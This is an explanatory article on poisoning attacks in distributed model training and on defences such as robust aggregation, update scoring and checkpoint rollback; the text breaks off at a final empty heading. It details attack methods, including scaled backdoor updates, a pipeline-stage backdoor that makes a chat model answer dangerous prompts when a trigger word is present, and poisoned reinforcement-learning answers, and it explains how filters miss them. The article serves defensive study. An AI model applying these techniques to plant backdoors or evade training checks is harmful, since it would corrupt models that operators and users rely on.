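# Data poisoning by untrusted contributors in distributed model training, and checkpoint rollback as a defence

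## How do parties who do not trust each other train one model?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps until its error on examples (the loss) is low. Large models need more computing power than most organisations own, and some useful data sits on devices whose owners will not share it. Distributed training gets around both limits by spreading the work over many machines. In a company's own data centre, one operator controls all the machines, but in the systems described here they belong to separate, often anonymous parties who send in their work over a network.

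Any of these contributors can poison the shared model by sending corrupted work, either to make the model worse or to plant hidden behaviour in it. The operator may notice only after honest contributors have spent many rounds building on the damaged model. The operator can restore a checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, from before the attack, but this discards the honest work done since. Whether a better remedy is possible depends on what contributors send, how the system combines it, and what the operator has saved.

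### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, a method for repairing poisoned models, describe a round of federated learning, in which contributors keep their data to themselves. Google uses it to train next-word prediction for its Gboard phone keyboard. A server sends the current model to the contributors. Each contributor computes an update from its own data and sends it back. The server combines the updates and changes the model:

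w(t+1) = w(t) − η·A(g1, …, gn)

Here w(t) is the list of all the model's weights at the start of round t, and w(t+1) is the list after the round. There are n contributors, and gi is the update from contributor i. In the simplest case gi is a gradient, which lists, for each weight, how fast the loss on that contributor's data rises as the weight increases. The formula has a minus sign because training should move the weights the opposite way, to reduce the loss. A is the aggregation rule, which combines the n updates into one. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

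The best-known aggregation rule, FedAvg, averages the contributors' updates, weighted by dataset size. Suppose three contributors with equal amounts of data report gradients of 2, 3 and 4 for one model parameter, and the learning rate η is 0.1. The average gradient is 3, so the parameter falls by 0.3.

In the next round, every contributor computes its update at w(t+1), which includes whatever the server accepted in round t. So a bad update also changes what honest contributors compute afterwards, even if its sender never takes part again.

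*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large run over the internet that follows the same pattern with some changes. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter language model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, and anyone with at least eight high-end GPUs could take part. Because sending a gradient after every step would have been too slow, each contributor trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and took the old weights minus the new ones as its update. It compressed the update by keeping only the 64 largest entries in every block of 4,096 and rounding each to two bits. A validator scored the submissions and chose which ones counted. All contributors downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and subtracted the average from the old weights, so everyone ended the round with the same model. For most of the run η was 1, so, compression aside, the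 new shared model was the average of the chosen contributors' local models.

### What a contributor sends

Covenant-72B was trained with data parallelism, in which every contributor holds the whole model and works on a different portion of the data. Federated learning has the same structure, except that the data are private, so the operator cannot inspect them. In both, each of the n contributors sends a weight update, so the aggregation rule receives n updates that it can compare.

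Pipeline parallelism suits contributors whose machines cannot hold the whole model. It cuts the network into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and puts each stage on different machines. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used seven stages to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days on 330 contributor machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. Coordinating processes called trainers send each piece of text through the pipeline. A worker receives activations, the intermediate numbers that the previous stage produced, runs its own layers on them and returns new activations. Once the last stage has computed the loss, gradients of those activations pass through the stages in reverse order. The gradients of the weights never leave the worker, which applies them to its own copy of the stage's weights. Every 20 steps, the workers that hold the same stage average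 their weights to keep their copies from drifting apart.

A dishonest worker in such a system can therefore corrupt training in two ways, through the activations and activation gradients it passes on and through the weights it submits for averaging. Corrupted activations and gradients feed directly into other workers' computations. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that an error from an early stage can grow as it passes through the network and cross a detection threshold only several stages later, where honest workers appear to be at fault. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) considers an attacker who holds one intermediate stage and sees neither the input text nor the text the model generates. The attacker nonetheless aims to plant a backdoor that makes the model answer unsafe prompts.

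Split learning also divides the network, but between a powerful server and clients with weak devices and private data. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) describes the common U-shaped version. The client runs its data through the first few layers (the head) and sends the result to the server. The server runs the large middle part (the backbone) and sends its result back, and the client runs the last layers (the tail) and computes the loss. Gradients then pass back through the same layers in reverse. When a client has finished training, it hands its head and tail to the next client. Because clients train one after another, there are no simultaneous updates to average. Even two clients with identical data would produce different models, because each starts from its predecessor's. Rieger and colleagues therefore argue that defences based on comparing contributors' updates do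 not carry over to split learning. If one client poisons the model, every later client starts training from the poisoned version.

In decentralised reinforcement learning, contributors exchange text rather than weights, so their models can have different architectures. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies a version based on GRPO, a method in which a language model writes several answers to the same question and learns from the better ones. Contributors generate answers and share them with everyone. Each contributor then scores all the answers with a reward function, usually a simple check of the format and the final answer, and updates its own model. An answer's influence depends on its advantage, (r − μ)/σ, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that question. The same advantage applies to every token in the answer,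 so an answer with a correct result and an unwanted sentence in the middle reinforces that sentence too.

### Who may be dishonest

Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may behave in any way. The word comes from an allegory about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan of attack although some of them are traitors. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues applied the idea to the formula above in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017), where up to f of the n workers may submit arbitrary vectors in place of gradients. They assumed that these workers can cooperate and have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates. *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) uses a similar definition and assumes that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine.

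A threat model states what a defence assumes about its opponents. These assumptions vary a good deal between arrangements, and a result under one set may not hold under another. For example, *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same U-shaped split learning as Rieger and colleagues but places no limit on the number of malicious clients.

| Work | What contributors send | Dishonest share | Do attackers cooperate? | Whom the work trusts |
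|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues | Gradients | f of n workers, with 2f + 2 < n | Yes | The server |
| Cao and colleagues | Weight updates | No stated limit | Yes, under one attacker | The server |
| Dolatabadi and colleagues | Activations and their gradients | Under half at each stage | Not at first; later yes | Verifier machines between stages; workers on the first and last layers |
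| Rieger and colleagues | Activations, gradients, then head and tail | At most N/2 − 1 of N clients | Yes, under one attacker | The server |
| Sheybani and colleagues | Activations, gradients, then head and tail | No limit | Yes | The server, at least not to side with attackers |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Generated text | 25% in the main tests | Yes | No central party; each contributor scores the text itself |

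Most of these works trust whoever coordinates the run. Rieger and colleagues argue that the server's operator has an incentive to behave honestly because it is identifiable and has a reputation to lose, while a client may be an anonymous phone. The open language-model runs also rely on trusted parties more than the word "permissionless" suggests. In the Agora run, the operator's software admitted newcomers and assigned them to stages, and the operator's machines saved the checkpoints and were the only ones to compute the weight averages. Covenant-72B depended on its validator. Any form of rollback needs a trusted party to keep the old states and decide which one to restore.

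Assumed limits on the share of dishonest participants deserve more suspicion in open systems. Cao and colleagues allow for malicious clients that are either genuine ones an attacker has taken over or fake ones the attacker has registered. If registering is easy, a limit of "fewer than half" is a poor guide to how many separate people would have to turn dishonest to exceed it. Blagoev and colleagues note that one attacker among four contributors and two among eight both supply a quarter of the answers, and that this fraction is what matters for the models trained on those answers.

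### Poisoned data, forged updates and broken machines

An attacker can poison its own training data and then compute the weight update as the rules require, or it can skip the computation and forge an update that suits its purpose. Cao and colleagues test a backdoor attack that combines elements of both, in which malicious clients train on doctored examples and then multiply the resulting update by a large factor before sending it. A proof that a contributor ran the training code correctly would expose a forged update, but not one computed faithfully from bad data. In decentralised reinforcement learning, the two methods are nearly the same because the text a contributor sends is itself training data for everyone else.

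Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse across the board, and a successful one raises the error rate on ordinary tests. Rieger and colleagues define a backdoor as an attack that makes the model output the attacker's chosen label on any input containing the attacker's trigger, and what a clean model would output on any other input. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. An operator who does not know the trigger cannot compute this rate, and ordinary accuracy does not reveal the backdoor, so a backdoor is more likely than an untargeted attack to stay in a model for a long time before anyone finds it.

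Faulty hardware can make a contribution bad without anyone intending harm. In silent data corruption, the hardware returns a wrong result without any error signal. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's count of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while training Gemini. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and trained identical models on each of them alongside a healthy machine. The errors within a single step looked minor, reaching about 5% of the size of the true gradient on the worst machine. Over many steps, however, the weights drifted away from those of the healthy copy, even though the loss during pretraining stayed similar. During fine-tuning, some machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases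 ruined the weights completely. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the size of the immediate error does not reliably predict the harm, since some errors fade as training continues and others bias later updates.

Tracing such faults is hard even for an operator with full access to every machine. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The operator of an open run cannot log in to a contributor's computer and run diagnostics, so it may never learn whether a bad update came from malice or a failing chip. The definition of a Byzantine participant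 covers both, but an attacker can study the aggregation rule and coordinate with others, so a defence that copes with faults may still fail against an attack.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint has to contain more than the model. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that a training job at ByteDance saves the weights, the states of the optimiser, data loader and random number generator, the step number and the learning-rate schedule.

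The optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest kind, shown in the formula for a round, multiplies the gradient by η and subtracts the result from the weights. Language-model training mostly uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (momentum) and one of their squares (variance). These averages are stored in the optimiser state, which takes up more room than the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 GB of weights and 82 GB of optimiser state, and emphasises that training cannot restart properly without the optimiser state. Because the averages include gradients from past rounds, they can include a poisoned one. An operator who then restored clean weights but kept the newer optimiser state would reintroduce part of the attack's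 effect.

The data loader's state records the position in the dataset, so a resumed run neither repeats nor skips examples. The random seeds fix the software's random choices. Both matter for rerunning the same rounds and getting the same result, but they are not always enough. To find faulty machines, Salpekar and colleagues also had to make every operation give identical output for identical input. Repeated runs then produced matching checkpoints, and any mismatch pointed to bad hardware.

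Loading a checkpoint file from an untrusted party is also a risk. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) warns that PyTorch, a widely used training library, saves by default in a format that can run code hidden in the file when someone loads it.

Open runs also spread the training state across contributors' machines. In Covenant-72B, each contributor kept its own optimiser state and a buffer of the parts of its past updates that compression had left out. Agora's workers never exchanged optimiser state either. A newcomer loaded a saved copy of its stage. If that copy was out of date, the newcomer spent 400 steps taking in the others' averaged weights and another 100 rebuilding its momentum and variance before its work counted. Avraham and colleagues recorded 607 departures during the run, so returning exactly to an earlier round could require private state from machines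 that have since left.

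## How does a bad contribution damage the shared model?

Suppose ten contributors train a model by plain averaging. For one weight, nine report an update of +1 and the tenth reports −19. The updates add up to −10, so the average is −1. The average would have been +1 if the tenth contributor had also been honest. The server subtracts the average from the weight, so a weight that should have fallen a little rises by the same amount instead.

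The attacker can set the average to any value this way. To get an average of T from n updates when the other contributors' updates add up to S, it sends nT − S. In the example, that is 10 × (−1) − 9 = −19. The attacker does not need to know S precisely, because averaging divides any error in its guess by n. If it had guessed 7 instead of 9, it would have sent −17, and the average would have been −0.8.

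Anyone looking at the ten numbers would notice the −19. A careful attacker therefore spreads the harmful change over several contributors and many rounds, or aims it at behaviour that nobody tests.

### Pushing every weight the wrong way

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) presents attacks whose values stay close to the honest ones. In each round, the attacker works out whether honest training would raise or lower each weight. The attacker's contributors then all submit values just beyond the honest range on the opposite side. The best-known version, the Trim attack, targets the trimmed mean, an aggregation rule that discards the few largest and smallest values for each weight and averages the rest.

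Discarding extreme values does not stop attackers from shifting the average. For example, a weight is currently 4, and eight honest contributors propose the whole numbers 1 to 8 as new values. Their average is 4.5, so the weight should rise. Two attackers both submit 0.9. Discarding the two lowest and two highest values removes both attackers' numbers, but also the honest 7 and 8. The remaining values, 1 to 6, average 3.5, so the weight falls. The spread of the honest values limits the error in any one round, but the attackers repeat the push in every round and the errors add up.

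Fang and colleagues ran the attack with 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, and measured the share of test images that the final model misclassified. For a small neural network trained on handwritten digits with the trimmed mean, the error rate rose from 6% to 23% when the attacker knew every honest contribution. It rose to 14% when the attacker had to estimate the honest range from what its own 20 contributors would have sent. For a larger network trained on images of tissue from cancer patients, the error rate rose from 17% to 69% in both cases. Full knowledge is unrealistic in federated learning, and Fang and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. An attacker may learn more in an open run such as Covenant-72B, where every contributor downloaded the chosen updates and could at least learn the usual range from earlier rounds.

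Cruder methods did much less damage. Random values drawn from the honest distribution left the error on digits at 7%. Training on wrongly labelled data had the same result on digits, but raised the error on tissue images to 37%. An attacker who can forge updates can do at least as much damage as one who can only poison data, because, as *FLTrust* (2020) points out, it can always compute an update from poisoned data and send that. Cao and colleagues, who use the Trim attack to test recovery, describe it as effective against plain averaging as well.

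### Planting a backdoor with a scaled update

To plant a backdoor, the attacker trains its local copy of the model on a mix of ordinary examples and examples that contain a trigger and carry the wrong label. If the attacker submits the resulting update unchanged, averaging dilutes it and the backdoor has little effect. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) overcame this by multiplying the update before sending it, a method they called model replacement. Late in training, honest contributors' updates nearly cancel out. Multiplying the attacker's update by the number of contributors then offsets the averaging, so the shared model effectively becomes the attacker's model.

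The main test used an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and 100 contributors, ten of whom the server picked at random in each round. The server applied only a tenth of the average of their changes, so the attacker had to multiply its own change by 100 for it to take full effect. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars with certain features, such as green paint or a racing stripe, as birds. These features occur naturally in photographs, so nobody has to tamper with an image later to trigger the backdoor. A single malicious update raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on the main task. Training on poisoned data without multiplying the change failed completely in the same test. When attackers could take part repeatedly, 1% of contributors multiplying their changes did as well as 20% who didn't. In a second experiment, on a word predictor trained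 on Reddit posts, about eight malicious contributors among 80,000 were enough for a backdoor accuracy of 50%.

Other work has found smaller gains from scaling. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) multiplied the malicious weights by 5 and by 10, which raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered ordinary accuracy. Cao and colleagues made 20% of their clients malicious in most tests and let them attack in every round. They scaled by 10 on handwritten digits and by 5 on two other datasets, but on a dataset of shopping records the success rate was about the same for any factor from 1 to 100. With 40 malicious clients out of 100, their backdoor had a 100% success rate on digits despite the trimmed mean.

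These results are compatible if scaling up a malicious update mainly compensates for controlling few contributors. When an attacker controls a fifth of the contributors, averaging weakens the malicious update only by a factor of five, and the attacker can try again in the next round. An attacker with a single contributor and only one chance needs to scale up the update.

Papers disagree on whether a lone attacker could succeed with model replacement. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it less realistic than poisoning over many rounds, but notes that a single client's backdoor may fade. *Curse or Redemption?* argues that privacy protections make it difficult to scale up a malicious update. This is true of differential privacy, which, as used in federated learning, caps how far one contributor can move the model. Bagdasaryan and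 colleagues found that it weakened their attack but also somewhat reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. Secure aggregation instead makes scaling easier, because the server sees only the sum of the updates and cannot tell that one of them is a hundred times too large.

### Corrupted signals in a pipeline

In a pipeline, a typical layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. During the backward pass, it receives g, the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and the gradient for W is g·xᵀ. If the previous stage sent a false x, an honest worker computes a wrong gradient and uses it to update its own weights. A false g corrupts the weights of workers at earlier stages in the same way. Replacing the attacker's stage with a clean copy would therefore leave damage in layers that the attacker never held.

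Dolatabadi and colleagues measured how much harm malicious workers do when there is no defence. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model on 128 workers, with eight workers at each of 16 stages. A quarter of the workers at each stage were malicious, and only a quarter of those attacked at any one time. The researchers measured validation loss, the model's error on text held back from training, after 5,000 steps. A run without attacks reached a loss of 3.82.

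| What the attackers sent | Loss when it replaced activations | Loss when it replaced activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Ones | 7.78 | 10.63 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 9.60 |
| Their own values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| Noise with the mean and spread of the true values | 7.68 | 4.18 |
| The true values with the sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.89 |

A loss of 11.76 is what a model would get by guessing uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, so zeroed activations left the model with no ability. The noise in the fifth row is harder to spot because its statistics look right, and it did far more damage when it replaced activations than when it replaced gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons why false activations can do more harm. Activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, so an attacker can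 alter them more in absolute terms. A false activation also disturbs every later layer in the forward pass and then every layer in the backward pass, while a false gradient reaches only the earlier layers. But false activations are not always worse. In the table, ones and random values did more harm as gradients, where they are far larger than the normal values.

In *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), Lu, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models while an attacker controlled a random middle stage of the pipeline in some share of the steps. The attacker either reversed the sign of the activations or replaced the gradients with noise. They measured the effect using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With 70% of steps attacked, reversed activations raised the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2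 model on Wikipedia text from 40 to 2,504. With 30% attacked, the results were erratic, and several attacked models scored better than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had overfitted, because the experiments left out dropout, a standard safeguard against overfitting. The 30% results are therefore weak evidence about how much corruption a pipeline can tolerate.

False activations can make honest workers at later stages look guilty, and false gradients can do the same to workers at earlier stages. Lu and colleagues proposed that each stage repeat its predecessor's calculation and raise an alarm if the results differ, but an alarm does not identify the culprit. If stage 5 raises one, the culprit may be stage 3, stage 4 or stage 5 itself, since a dishonest worker can raise a false alarm. Sending all traffic through a trusted server narrows the suspects to two. Dolatabadi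 and colleagues place trusted verifiers between the stages, and these attribute anomalies downstream of a flagged worker to that worker. Without such safeguards, an operator could expel an honest worker and undo its work while keeping the attacker.

### A backdoor from one middle stage

All these pipeline attacks aim to ruin the model. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, a study led by researchers at the decentralised-training company Gensyn, shows that an attacker who controls a single middle stage can also plant a backdoor. The attack targeted Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a one-billion-parameter chat model, split into four stages of four layers each. The attacker controlled the second stage while the other participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance.

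The attacker prepared a backdoor in advance on its own copy of the publicly available starting model. It froze the other three stages and trained only the second, so that the model answered dangerous requests when the prompt ended in the word "SUDO" and refused them otherwise. It then subtracted that stage's original weights from the new ones to get the changes that made up the backdoor. During the real run, the attacker added a tenth of these changes to its stage every 25 steps. The whole backdoor was in place after ten additions, a third of the way through the 750-step run.

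A separate safety classifier judged the results. With the trigger, the attacked model gave unsafe replies to 94% of dangerous prompts, compared with about 20% for a clean run, in which fine-tuning on finance had eroded some of the model's caution. Without the trigger, the attacked model behaved much like the clean one, according to Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle*, a plain account of the same work. Validation loss on the finance task hardly changed, whereas adding all the changes at once caused a large spike at the start. A further round of safety training erased the all-at-once version, but the gradual version still worked on more than 60% of dangerous prompts.

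The attacker needs to know the starting model and which layers it will hold. In an open run it will know the starting model, and it can prepare a set of changes for every possible stage. A bigger limitation is that the attacker in this experiment was the only worker holding its stage. In a run like Agora, several workers hold each stage and regularly average their weights, which would divide a lone attacker's additions by the number of copies. The attacker would have to scale them up, as in federated learning, or keep adding them for longer. The study does not test this case, and it covers only one small model.

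### Poisoned text in reinforcement learning

When contributors exchange answers instead of weights, the attacker only has to write answers that earn a high reward and also contain what the attacker wants the model to learn. Their effect depends on p, their share of all the answers to a question. Suppose the attacker's answers are correct and earn 1, while every honest answer is wrong and earns 0. The mean reward is then p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), so the advantage formula gives each poisoned answer an advantage of √((1−p)/p). Multiplying by p gives their combined weight in the update, √(p(1−p)). This is largest, at 0.5, when half the answers are poisoned, but it is still 0.4 when only a fifth are.

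A bad contribution has less effect on the shared model as the honest models improve, because their correct answers raise the mean reward. If every answer earns full reward, no answer has an advantage and the model learns nothing from them. Training is therefore most vulnerable early on, or on tasks the models still often get wrong.

Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. One of four contributors was malicious, and each result is the average of five runs. For every attack except the length attack, they measured success as the share of the honest models' own answers that contained the unwanted behaviour. Success rates were as high as 100%, in as few as 50 rounds.

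| Attack | What the honest models learned to do | Result | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Open their reasoning with "All hail to the thief" | Almost 100% within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Equation | Calculate 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 as 5 | About 90% | Failed | Attack worked until round 50, then faded |
| Code | Import a software library that the attacker could control | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
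| Length | Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Failed | Failed |

The attacker's share mattered less when contributors answered separate questions, and the equation attack lost little strength at lower shares. An attacker then controls all the answers to its own questions and can make half of them gibberish so that the poisoned half looks better by comparison. When all contributors answered the same questions, the text attack failed once the attacker's share was very low. Withholding the correct answers from contributors did not help, because the attacker did just as well by generating several solutions and treating the most common result as correct.

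The last two columns of the table show the defences that Blagoev and colleagues propose. The token check works only if everyone trains the same model. Each contributor runs an incoming answer through its own copy and rejects it if any token falls outside the 50 most likely at that point. An odd phrase fails this test, but "5" after "2 + 2 =" is likely enough to pass, and the long answers pass because the model itself generated them. Blagoev and colleagues also suggest, but did not build, a stricter version in which contributors publish their random seeds and use software that gives identical results on every machine. Others could then regenerate an answer exactly and reject anything that differs.

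The second defence has a separate 14-billion-parameter model read every answer and cancel the reward if it finds anything false or irrelevant. On a test set, it let through about 4% of the text attacks and under 2% of the equation attacks, but it also rejected a quarter of good honest solutions. A larger judge was not reliably better. One with 32 billion parameters accepted 37% of the text attacks, apparently because it focused on the mathematics and ignored the stray phrase. When the model being trained served as the judge, it learned to approve everything. None of the attackers in these tests knew about the defences, and Blagoev and colleagues expect that an attacker who did could write text to fool the judge.

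### Which damage shows in the loss

Many of the untargeted pipeline attacks at least doubled the validation loss, which no operator would miss, but some raised it only slightly. In tests by Dolatabadi and colleagues, reversing the sign of a random 1% of the entries in the activation gradients raised the final loss from 3.82 to 3.98. The researchers could see the increase by comparing it with a clean run, but the operator of a real run has no such comparison and may attribute a slightly high loss to the data or the learning rate.

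Backdoors such as the scaled update and Gensyn's have little or no effect on ordinary performance. The equation attack on reinforcement learning resembles a backdoor because it appears only where a problem calls for combining 2 and 2. It sharply lowered accuracy on such problems, but an operator would see the drop clearly only by testing the model on those problems separately.

Checking contributors one at a time may not be enough either. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied attackers who each poison a different stage of a language model's post-training. An attacker whose effect looks negligible when tested alone can still help plant a backdoor that none of the attackers could have planted separately. The study covers successive training stages, not contributors to a shared round, but an open run also takes in work from many parties over time.

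The loss curve can help an operator recover from an attack by showing when it happened. If the loss jumped in round 5,000, the operator can look for a checkpoint from shortly before that. But if a backdoor leaves the curve unchanged, the operator cannot tell from the loss which saved checkpoints are clean, even after someone finds the trigger or exposes the attacker.

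## Why do filters not stop all of it?

Rollback would be unnecessary if filters rejected every bad contribution before it changed the model. Researchers have tried replacing the average of workers' updates with a formula that resists extreme values, testing whether each update improves the model, checking whether a worker's output is within its usual range, and recomputing a random sample of the work. Each method stops some attacks completely, but none stops all of them, and several need many rounds to identify an attacker.

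### Replacing the average

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two simple alternatives to the average. For each weight, the coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that contributors sent, or the average of the middle two if the number of values is even. The trimmed mean, which the Trim attack targets, removes a fixed fraction of the highest values and the same fraction of the lowest, then averages the rest.

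In the earlier example, nine contributors sent +1 and an attacker sent −19, so the average was −1. The fifth and sixth values in the sorted list are both +1, so the median is +1. A trimmed mean that removes a tenth of the values at each end drops the −19 and one +1, and the remaining eight also average +1. A more extreme value from the attacker would change neither result.

A second attacker sending −19 defeats this trimmed mean, because one −19 survives alongside seven honest values and the result is −1.5. The operator has to trim at least as large a fraction as the attackers' share. It can only guess that share, and trimming more discards more honest work. The median is still +1 with four attackers out of ten. With five, the two middle values are −19 and +1, which average −9, and with six the attackers choose the result. Yin and colleagues also proved, for a class of simple problems, that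 attackers cause some error under any rule. Adding contributors does not remove this error if the attackers' share stays the same.

Both rules also rely on honest contributors sending similar values. Suppose 21 honest contributors hold different data, and 11 report +1 for a weight while ten report −1. The average is about 0.05, so the weight should hardly move, but the median is +1. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the effect by training a model to recognise handwritten digits, with 20 contributors, no attackers and some digits much rarer than others. Plain averaging gave 98.8% accuracy whether or not all contributors had the same mix of digits. The median gave 97.7% when the mix was the same, but only 80.4% when it differed, because the model learned only the most common digits.

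Attackers can exploit differences between honest contributors without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, all the malicious contributors copy one honest contributor's update, which gives that contributor's data too much influence. A filter that judges updates by their values has no basis for rejecting a copy of a genuine one. When five of 25 contributors were copying, accuracy fell to 64% with the median as the defence, compared with 93% under plain averaging, which filters nothing.

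Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, in which the server groups the updates at random, averages each group and takes the median of the group averages. These averages differ less from one another than single updates do, which brings the median closer to the true mean. But one attacker corrupts its whole group's average. Three attackers among ten contributors cannot control the ordinary median. If the server pairs the contributors at random, however, the three attackers land in different pairs two times out of three, and they then control the median of the five pair averages.

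### Shifts too small to see in one round

The Trim attack showed that attackers can stay close to the honest range and push the same way in every round. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proved that this weakness affects every rule without a memory. Such a rule gives the same result if someone shuffles which contributor sent which update within each round. The median and the trimmed mean both fit this description. Even on some simple problems with a bowl-shaped loss, attackers can keep the model's expected loss above the minimum by an amount of order

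δσ²/μ

however long training continues, provided there are enough contributors. Here δ is the attackers' share, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, and μ measures how steeply the bowl curves. Noisier honest gradients give attackers more room to hide.

The proposed remedy gets this memory from momentum. Each contributor sends a running average of its own gradients, which reduces random noise but preserves a steady push. The server combines these averages by centred clipping. It starts from a guess at the true average, such as the previous round's result, moves any update beyond a set distance from the guess back to that distance, and then averages. Suppose the guess in the ten-contributor example is +1 and the maximum distance is 2. The server moves the −19 to −1, and the average is 0.8. Centred clipping also did well in the digit tests with differing data, reaching 98.8% accuracy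 without attackers and 91.5% under the mimic attack.

Clipping limits each attacker's influence in a round but does not eliminate it. The method also requires a way to recognise the same contributor from one round to the next. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set of contributors could be dishonest in each round, no method would reach the optimum. They suggest registering participants in advance, which the organisers of an open run may not want to do.

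### Backdoors that resemble honest work

An attacker planting a backdoor wants ordinary accuracy to stay high, so most of its update does what an honest update would. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025) tested several filters on an image classifier with 100 contributors. With two of them, Foolsgold and Lockdown, ordinary accuracy was about 83% and the attack success rate was 99.99%. Another defence, which reverses the change to a weight when contributors disagree about its direction, reduced the success rate to 5% but also lowered accuracy to 57%.

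Some robust rules did worse than no defence. In a test with 20 contributors, the backdoor succeeded 68% of the time under plain averaging and 90% of the time under the geometric median, which picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

Xu and colleagues' own filter, AlignIns, filters updates by direction instead of size. It measures the angle between each update and the current model, and checks whether the signs of the update's largest entries match the majority's. It discards updates that are unusual on either measure and limits the size of the rest. In the test with 100 contributors, it held the attack success rate to 0.9% and kept accuracy at 85%. This is a strong result, but it comes from small image models, and both measures depend on how honest updates are distributed. Without the size limit, the two direction checks still let the backdoor succeed 47% of the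 time when contributors had different data.

### Testing whether an update helps

A validator can apply a submitted update to a copy of the model and see whether the loss falls. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, built a system called Gauntlet on this idea. They used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could join without approval, and contributors earned cryptocurrency tokens for useful work. Covenant-72B later used Gauntlet for a model 60 times as large. The basic score for an update Δ is

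score(Δ, D) = L(w, D) − L(w − sΔ, D)

where L(w, D) is the current model's loss on a sample of text D, and s is a step size smaller than the learning rate. If the update lowers the loss from 3.200 to 3.195, it scores 0.005. If it raises the loss, the score is negative.

This score alone would reward a contributor who copied someone else's update. The validator therefore assigns each contributor its own text in each round and computes the score twice, once on the assigned text and once on other, random text. An honest update should help more with the text it was trained on. The validator records +1 if the score is higher on the assigned text and −1 if it is not, and keeps a running average. An honest contributor's average rises above zero over time, while a copier's stays near zero.

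Scores vary widely between rounds even when a contributor's behaviour doesn't change, so Gauntlet relies on rankings. In each round, the validator compares a few randomly chosen contributors and feeds their order into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games. It multiplies the resulting rating by the running average from the assigned-text check. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator compared five contributors per round, and only updates from the 15 contributors with the highest final scores counted. Checks that needed less computation covered more contributors and tested for late uploads, wrong formats and out-of-sync local models.

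With 30 contributors, testing five per round would mean an average wait of six rounds between tests. In that time, a contributor with a good rating could turn malicious and keep its place among the 15. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one huge update could disrupt training before its sender's rating fell, so they rescale the updates to equal size before combining them. They kept a similar safeguard in Covenant-72B, scaling updates relative to the median size. Rescaling stops one update from dominating but does not show whether the update is honest.

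The evidence that the ratings work comes from ordinary training. In simulations, a contributor that trained on twice as much text rose in the ratings, and one that was three rounds behind fell, but neither was an attacker.

Loss scoring can miss a backdoor because the validator's text almost never contains the trigger. If a fraction q of the text contains the trigger, a change in the loss on that text moves the average by only q times as much, and q is practically zero for a trigger the attacker invented. The attacker can train properly on its assigned text, add some poisoned examples and submit the combined update, which can pass both tests. Gauntlet deliberately permits extra data because Lidin and colleagues want to reward contributors who find better ways to train.

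### Watching for unusual signals

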